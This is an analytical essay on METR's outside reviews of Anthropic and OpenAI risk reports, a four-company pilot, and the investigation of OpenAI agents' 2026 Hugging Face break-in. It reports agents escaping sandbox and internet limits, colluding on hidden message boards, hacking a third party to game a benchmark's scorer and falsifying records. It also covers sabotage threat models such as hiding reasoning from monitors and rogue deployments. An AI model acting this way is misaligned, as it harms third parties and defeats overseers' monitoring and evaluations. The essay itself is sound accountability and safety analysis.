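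METR's silence about a model is therefore uninformative, and Barnes has tried to discourage people from relying on it. In a podcast recorded in February 2025, *The most important graph in AI right now*, she wanted to dispel the idea that "The experts would be telling us if it really was time to freak out." She said that the experts were not on top of the problem and that, to the extent she was an expert, she was telling people to freak out.

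## Deeper access from late 2025: reviews of risk reports and a four-company pilot

In the autumn of 2025, METR began publishing opinions on whether a company's own case for safety was sound. It has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the risk from its models is acceptable. In early 2026, it assessed four companies at once. For most of this work, companies showed METR much more than they had in the 2023 tests.

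### How a review of a risk report works

Reviewers of a risk report judge whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion, rather than scoring a model on a test. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They looked at nine ways this could happen with Claude Opus 4 or 4.1, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Their argument relied on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

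An appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR checked this. On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR an unredacted draft that showed which passages Anthropic planned to remove. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel, read a critique by its internal stress-testing team, and talk to Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of Opus 4. METR also asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist like the one it had used with OpenAI.

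This time METR tried to check the answers. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them, so that it would be more likely to detect a false answer. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had managed to interview only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that person's account and the company's, which is only mildly reassuring.

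The follow-up questions were more productive. Anthropic had answered on the checklist that its training put negligible pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for stating bad intentions may learn to hide them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but METR could not have found the mistake without Anthropic's help.

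METR agreed that the risk was very low. An earlier version of its review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 and 9, mainly because Anthropic had improved the report. METR's main remaining disagreement was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals by something like instinct, without writing them down where a monitor could read them. METR considered this unlikely, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

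Anthropic had also asked METR to judge the redactions publicly. METR found them small, clearly marked and justified on balance. Only two mattered to its assessment. One concerned how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and the other concerned how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic told readers what kind of information it had withheld in those two places. METR's public judgment is more useful than a notice that text is missing, because METR had read the hidden text and vouched for the decision to withhold it.

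Before METR published its review, Anthropic checked it under the same kind of informal understanding that METR had with OpenAI, and changed nothing.

METR acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. It could ask about gaps it noticed, but it mostly had to trust the answers. For example, it couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of computing power. When it asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report, Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risks, but a dishonest company would give the same answer even if it had received some.

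### Two reviews of the case for Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several supporting claims were weak. It worried most that the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests and behaved better in them. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested they might have missed more.

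METR reviewed two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and recommended that readers use its review of the earlier one because that was the version Anthropic first submitted. This is good practice, because if METR had published only its review of the corrected version, readers would have seen a more favorable opinion and would not have known how the argument looked before an outsider checked it.

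METR's May review was much more critical. It covered a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on the danger of AI automating research and development. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low with Opus 4.6 or any less capable model it had made. METR wrote that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and the framing of its questions, and said its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, Anthropic had argued mainly about full automation, and METR thought it had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do the research alone. That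 possibility became the main subject of METR's work at Anthropic later in the year.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. But since the model's release, METR's own evaluations had indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. Similarly, METR had been more confident in March because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident.

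In both cases, METR's agreement depended partly on evidence that Anthropic could not have had when it released the model. The agreement is good news about Opus 4.6, but it is much weaker evidence that Anthropic's risk assessment process would catch a more dangerous model before release. Someone who heard only that METR had agreed with Anthropic would miss this difference.

Anthropic responded by preparing changes to the report, which METR assessed in a second document, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. This review mentions that Anthropic relied substantially on evidence it had not made public, including internal evaluations and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have left this evidence out, so the public got less help on that point than it had in October 2025.

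### The August 2026 report and a factor of two

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August 2026. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's opinion of one section as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called the review relatively lightweight and used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in a heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

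On 15 October, five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that under this arrangement Anthropic could not veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices, but could require narrow redactions, which METR could question in public. Jurkovic and colleagues stated at the top of the review that they had started under older terms and did not have the new access. Without that statement, readers would naturally have assumed from the dates that they did.

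The same confusion could arise with Anthropic's other evaluators, because the company is developing three tiers of access. According to CNA, evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish, while those in the upper two do not. SecureBio, which was reviewing the report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, started in the lowest tier. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review.

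On 5 November, after about eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data, METR published two more documents. One was its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed low catastrophic risks, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

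*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private wording on how much AI had sped up its research. Publicly, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

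Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate, so it wasn't false, and the private version expressed doubts in both directions. But people who read "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily have imagined a factor of 1.3. Neither they nor a reviewer with only the public text could have known that the company thought it might already have passed 2, which is a strong argument for showing reviewers the private version.

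### What METR could not publish in November

METR's other document that day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reported its own measurement. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research.

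Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with important staff, according to passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It excluded particularly sensitive topics from the interviews and withheld information from METR in a few cases. METR then sent the company a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything in it that wasn't public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

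METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR said so in a redaction statement at the top of the assessment and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Without that statement, people would have assumed that the published evidence had convinced METR. Much of this evidence came from Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. A sceptic could reasonably reject METR's conclusion based on the published numbers and still be wrong, because METR had also seen unpublished evidence.

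Mowshowitz thought METR was implying that the redacted evidence made a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about them. Another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from the same material. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than would be ideal, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) put it.

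Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, answered the same day in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and admitted, "We redacted a lot", which made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could help other companies accelerate, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He didn't address the criticism that the August report had understated the acceleration.

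He did promise an analysis of where the company stood against its safety policy, which has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met that threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

McCandlish's safety argument for the redactions is serious. If faster progress is dangerous, so is publishing how to achieve it. But the redactions also protected Anthropic's lead over its competitors shortly before its planned public share sale, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted. It would help if a second organisation could read the full report and say whether the redacted evidence supported METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

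### The four-company pilot

When METR reviews a risk report, the company has already decided which dangers to discuss and how to argue about them. METR also wanted to make its own assessments, and tried to do so in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

According to METR, each company gave it access to the most capable models the company had in-house between 16 February and 16 March, including the models' raw reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do and how its staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

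METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them very hard to stop. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months.

None of the companies had the right to approve the public text, and METR counted this as progress. They received a draft one week before publication, explicitly as a notice, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR told its supporters in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that the access had let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. It added that periodic assessments of a whole company looked much more promising than assessments tied to the release of a single model. That seems right for dangers that arise inside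 a company, since staff can use a model for months before customers do. METR staff have also looked for weaknesses in the internal systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents.

Yet METR warned that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Under its terms, any company could make what METR calls a silent exit, leaving without the public learning that it had ever taken part, as long as it had not yet approved the release of any of its non-public information.

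The companies approved information for publication only after METR had written its private reports, so it appears that a company could have read METR's assessment, disliked it and withdrawn. It had no veto over the public report, but by withdrawing it could have kept its own part out. Outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company did this. The four that stayed may also have had the least to fear, so the findings could make the rest of the industry look safer than it is.

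Being able to leave silently also gives a company some influence over the evaluator, even if it never leaves. METR would lose weeks of work and an important participant if a company walked out, and both sides know this when they argue about wording. METR could reduce the problem by announcing how many companies had started, but there are so few frontier developers that people would soon guess which one was missing. Naming the participants at the start would solve the problem, though some might then refuse to join.

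The companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admitted was subjective. The pilot's redaction statement says that, except where the report notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. Many other details could still have been removed, and METR said that "a number of interesting pieces of color" were. The statement therefore can't be compared directly with the one from October 2026, when Anthropic redacted nothing.

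METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly to protect its relationships with the companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". Cutting such claims is reasonable, but METR may have been less strict with flattering claims of the same quality. It also tried not to invite safety comparisons between the companies, although these are one of the most useful things such a report could offer customers and legislators, and would have given a company that compared badly a reason to improve.

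A reader commented beneath METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR needs companies mainly for access to unreleased models, which its donors can't provide. It relies on donations for funding and, according to its *Updates*, raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

METR deserves credit for publishing all this, since an outsider could have discovered very little of it. METR stood by its conclusions and wrote that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

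### How others described the work

Bowman and colleagues introduced METR's 2025 work as "an independent review". They had published an internal review alongside it, so the word mainly meant that METR's review came from outside. McCandlish went further in November 2026, writing that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". METR may well have had that independence, but it was not equally free to publish its reasons, as he acknowledged later in the same post. METR also uses the word in the title of its November assessment.

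The Associated Press story that KSL carried called METR an "independent monitoring group". "Monitoring" suggests a more permanent role than METR had, since Anthropic had invited it to study a few specific questions for a few months. The rest of the story was careful, explaining that Anthropic had supplied the data and that the company's redactions limited what METR could say. Infobae devoted a section to the redactions and wrote in its heading that Anthropic had hidden most of the key evidence. The press did better here than it had with GPT-4 in 2023, probably because METR had put the limits at the top of the page.

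The pilot's terms were easier to miss. In *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, the advocacy group Secure AI Now presented the pilot as a good model for what Congress should require, praising the assessment's "independence from the companies being evaluated" and the companies' lack of approval rights. The companies did lack approval rights, but the claim of independence is hard to reconcile with METR's account of how its need for good relationships affected the pilot's design and METR's decisions during it.

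### Does voluntary evaluation help the companies too much?

Arguably, METR should not do this work on such terms, however honestly it describes them. A drug company has to convince a regulator that its product is safe enough before selling it, but an AI company that volunteers for a review publishes its own argument, invites an organisation to comment, and can carry on whatever that organisation says. Anyone who thinks the company should stop has to prove that the danger is real, using evidence that the company controls. The company also gains a reputation for welcoming scrutiny, which may make a legal requirement seem less urgent.

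METR's review of May 2026 fits this description closely. Anthropic had failed to make its case, but METR found better evidence for the same conclusion, in effect doing part of the company's job. As far as the public knows, the only consequence was a revised report. The objection also applies to whether a review happens at all. In its safety policy, Anthropic promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public outside review, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep it to its public mission, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*.

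The obvious reply is that refusing to review the reports would not have put the burden of proof back on Anthropic. The company could have published the same reports without a review, or found a less demanding reviewer. The public would not have learned that the survey evidence was poor, or that "not yet by a factor of 2" meant something very close to 2. The alternative to a voluntary review was probably no review, since most information about these risks already comes from the companies and the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves.

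Supporters also see voluntary assessments as preparation for compulsory ones. METR has called regular third-party risk assessment one of the most valuable steps that developers and policymakers can take, and someone has to work out how to do it before a law can sensibly require it. This argument is persuasive as long as legislators copy only the parts that suit a compulsory scheme. METR offered silent exits to get companies to volunteer, but a legislature can require companies to take part and would gain nothing by keeping them.

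These replies seem good enough to justify METR's decision to take part. They don't fully answer the worry about the burden of proof, which depends a good deal on how a reviewer words its verdict. The company still has to prove its case if the reviewer writes "the report does not support its conclusion", but not if the reviewer writes "we agree that the risk is very low". In May, METR wrote both in substance and put the criticism first, but a company quoting the review would have every reason to choose the agreement instead.

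## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in 2026

METR's reviews of risk reports mostly concerned harm that AI models might do, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models did actual harm. The company was measuring their hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. The AI agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many got around both restrictions, shared ideas on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

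OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate. In their report, published on 26 August, they revealed a good deal about the attack and were frank about the report's limits. But the investigation was narrower than most descriptions suggested.

### The terms of the investigation

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work that evening. They planned to spend two days at the company, but OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August and again for 15 and 16 August, for a total of six days.

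OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. Virtually all the transcripts the investigators read came from 7 July or later, which has caused some confusion about the dates. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the report, also gave 7 to 13 July as the period OpenAI had defined.

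OpenAI said it chose the start date because that was when a model first gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services, and the end date because that was when the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. The transcripts supported the end date, but checking the start date was outside the investigation's scope. These dates are sensible limits for studying the attack on Hugging Face, but the investigators did not examine the unauthorised message boards that OpenAI's agents had been using since May, or the agents' later full takeover of a research cluster inside OpenAI between 13 and 19 July.

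The investigators had seven questions to answer. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of ExploitGym contributed to the misbehaviour. This was a fair question, since ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks tended to look for ways to cheat. But the agreement left out another possible cause, OpenAI's training of the models.

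About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, which the investigators could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant no outsider could see how the model behaved in similar situations. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data and OpenAI decided what to provide. They did speak to nine of its researchers in some depth.

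By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, which three people could not read in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that made up the other 5% or so of the attackers. They wrote that they couldn't rule out that the model had lied to them. They noticed no lies but found mistakes. One agent missed a large amount of data when making a chart, and another described an attacker's conduct without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. The investigators ran 12 searches across all the transcripts and had no time to absorb much of the analysis from three of the searches, including one for attempts to evade security checks.

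METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by the investigators' estimate. This access seems unlikely to have made them favor OpenAI, since they used it for the investigation itself. But it shows how much they depended on OpenAI, which supplied the evidence, the model that read most of it and the computing power to run that model.

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. It removed some numbers and some details of how the main model was trained and used. It also limited the public report to 30 verbatim extracts from agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and labeled them as such. In their redaction statement, they say that, except where the report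 notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions.

OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. Two months earlier, METR had said that OpenAI's review of its GPT-5.6 Sol report did not alter the tone. In a footnote, the investigators said that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They stood by their substantive claims. Readers therefore have good reason to trust the report's findings, but can infer little from its polite tone.

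### What the investigators did not examine

Under the agreement, the investigators did not assess:

- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the agents had penetrated the systems they attacked
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate

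Whether the incident was part of a broader pattern soon became an important question. The report mentions in a footnote that OpenAI researchers had told the investigators that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. By 9 September, other researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026). In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. The count is one side's allegation in a lawsuit, but there would still be a pattern if only a fraction of those incidents were confirmed.

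METR and Redwood had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, and they hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it came out on 26 August. In that report, OpenAI wrote that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also wrote that running the model with the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely. Both claims may be true, but the outside investigation didn't check them. Because the two reports appeared on the same day and OpenAI's mentioned the investigation near the top, a reader could easily have thought that the investigators had checked OpenAI's account.

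OpenAI was more candid about its failures than it had to be. It admitted that an internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, and that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July hadn't understood what was going on. The monitors it used elsewhere were not running on these tests. It also said that external advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, had helped validate its findings. But the public knows about the missed warnings only from OpenAI, and an outside investigation could have looked into whether there were others.

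### How people described it

OpenAI (2026) accurately described the work as "a third-party assessment of the model behavior" when it announced it on 29 July, and again in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The company's post of 26 August was slightly more generous, calling the work an "independent investigation of model alignment issues involved in this incident". The investigators had agreed not to study one of the main alignment issues, which was how the models had come to behave this way.

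SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* called the work "an independent review of the incident" without mentioning its limits. Someone who read only that would probably assume outsiders had looked into why OpenAI took so long to notice. Forlini was more careful and told readers in the third paragraph that OpenAI had restricted the dates.

The investigators also put "independent" in their title, but the title includes the word "brief" and lists the three things they studied. "Independent" seems to describe fairly how they reached their conclusions. It fits the investigation as a whole less well, because OpenAI set the dates, had to agree to the questions, selected much of the evidence and could redact the result.

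Senator Richard Blumenthal put this criticism to Sam Altman in the letter of 9 September. He cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit, allowed access to only one week of data, and limited other access. He asked whether the company had denied METR and Redwood anything they requested, and whether it had given them data about the German website. He asked for answers by 24 September and argued that the affair showed the need for his bill on mandatory audits.

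The investigators' own account supports most of this. The formal period was longer than a week, but the evidence spanned barely more than a week. Their timeline also partly answers whether OpenAI denied requests, and it describes something closer to a delay than a refusal. On 3 August they sent OpenAI an optional proposal for much broader data and said they were happy to continue without it, provided they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose to continue without it, saying the data would take substantial time to gather, then provided much of what they wanted two weeks later.

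Blumenthal criticized the arrangement, but calling the investigation an "audit" also made it sound more like supervision than it was. The investigators had claimed less than that, since they gave no verdict on OpenAI.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) made a different objection, that the investigators' methods were weak. The article, which discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, cited the investigators' reliance on AI agents and Greenblatt's admission in August that there was a lack of "good approaches" for understanding what many AI agents are doing together. The lack of good approaches is a real limitation, but it isn't evidence that the investigators lacked independence, because OpenAI's own staff face the same problem whenever they try to supervise thousands of agents.

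### Why the report was valuable anyway

Wijk and colleagues gave the public its first detailed account of the agents' behavior. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to the test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. News stories had generally said instead that they were trying to steal the answers.

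The investigators also found that at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained records that the agents had falsified. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents seemed to want to fool the scoring program rather than people. The falsification still matters because developers use such records to supervise their models. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. A search of the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so.

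The public learned some of this only because the investigators doubted that their evidence was complete and OpenAI responded. On the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more. To find out how much they were missing, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages from the message board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to transcripts they had. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

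OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. The transcripts were chosen by a simple search much like one the investigators had proposed. The investigators took another 100 messages and found the exact point at which an agent had written each of 93 of them. They believed they had also identified who had written six of the others. They discovered the falsified records on this visit.

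OpenAI deserves credit for extending the visits voluntarily, in the middle of its own investigation. But these events also count against the original plan. If the investigators had left permanently after two days, they would have published a report based on less than a third of the activity and missed one of its most important findings. They would have said that their data might be incomplete, but many people would still have called it an independent investigation.

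Wijk and colleagues wrote that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". It sets a good precedent for showing outsiders raw evidence early, but other companies could also cite it to justify letting the company under investigation choose the dates and rule out questions about its own conduct.

The investigation may also be hard to repeat. The investigators needed to read the agents' reasoning. Blumenthal's letter cites warnings from safety researchers, including some OpenAI had relied on for this investigation, that technical changes in OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, could make similar work harder.

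### METR's own proposal for such investigations

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents (summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). METR wanted companies to log every incident in which their agents misbehaved and to investigate the worst ones thoroughly, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it in depth. It had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in its Frontier Risk Report, so it had reason to think that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated case.

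The table compares the access and questions in METR's proposal with what its investigators got.

| What METR proposed | What happened in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| See complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a bit over 90% of the message-board activity from 7 to 13 July |
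| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed questions |
| Trace the behaviour to its causes in training | Outside the agreed questions |
| Judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work | Outside the agreed questions |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, with further time for writing |

The investigators got a fairly good view of what the agents had done, but almost nothing that would have let them explain it. METR's proposal allowed for a narrower investigation to come first, to give people basic facts quickly. The August report is a good example of such a first step, and the investigators called their answers preliminary. But no second step has followed. None of the assessments that OpenAI announced in November was a fuller investigation of the July incident.

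### Altman's pledge and the three firings

On 12 September, three days after Blumenthal's letter, Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. He promised them "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Such access would have removed many of the limits on the August investigation, because employees can usually look through records and question colleagues without first agreeing on a list of topics.

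In October, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR and Redwood's investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reported both sides' accounts. Korbak reported being told, only verbally and without details, that the reason was "the way I communicated with METR". Balesni was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

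OpenAI said that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It gave reporters an internal memo that read, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment. Its confidentiality rules would probably have required it to stay silent whatever it knew, so its silence isn't evidence for either side.

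The three had sent OpenAI's safety leadership a letter urging it to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its safety researchers and outsiders. OpenAI said it strongly agreed but, as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out, it would have said so in any case. He thought a better test would be whether OpenAI met another of the letter's requests, to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

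Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the three did. There may be good legal or ethical reasons for that. But even if the firings were justified, they could make outside investigations worse. Wijk and colleagues wrote that it had helped that researchers were forthcoming. An employee who has seen the evaluators' main contact dismissed, and doesn't know which rule the contact broke, has a strong reason to say less to the next evaluator.

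### Whether OpenAI has kept the pledge

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that would work inside the company. OpenAI linked the programme to the companies' White House pledge of September but, according to Mowshowitz, didn't mention Altman's pledge.

The four organisations have different jobs. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment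 Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than an inspector.

This is considerably more access than outsiders got in 2023, but less than an employee has. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to bring in OpenAI before a substantive conversation. An employee could hardly report a problem quietly under that rule.

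Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction is defensible because employees can be mistaken, and Apollo may usefully disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. But Mowshowitz noticed a larger gap, which is that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The August investigation had also left this out.

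OpenAI answered that this kind of work has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it doesn't explain why the company had promised employee-like access two months earlier. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Balesni recalled that evaluators were already bargaining over small improvements in access in the week he left. He said nobody could give him a good answer when he asked why, given what Altman had promised.

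In early December, one of the evaluators also complained. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not providing the access it had committed to and was limiting the assessment to one part of a single model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) noted that neither side had identified a specific request OpenAI had refused. Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

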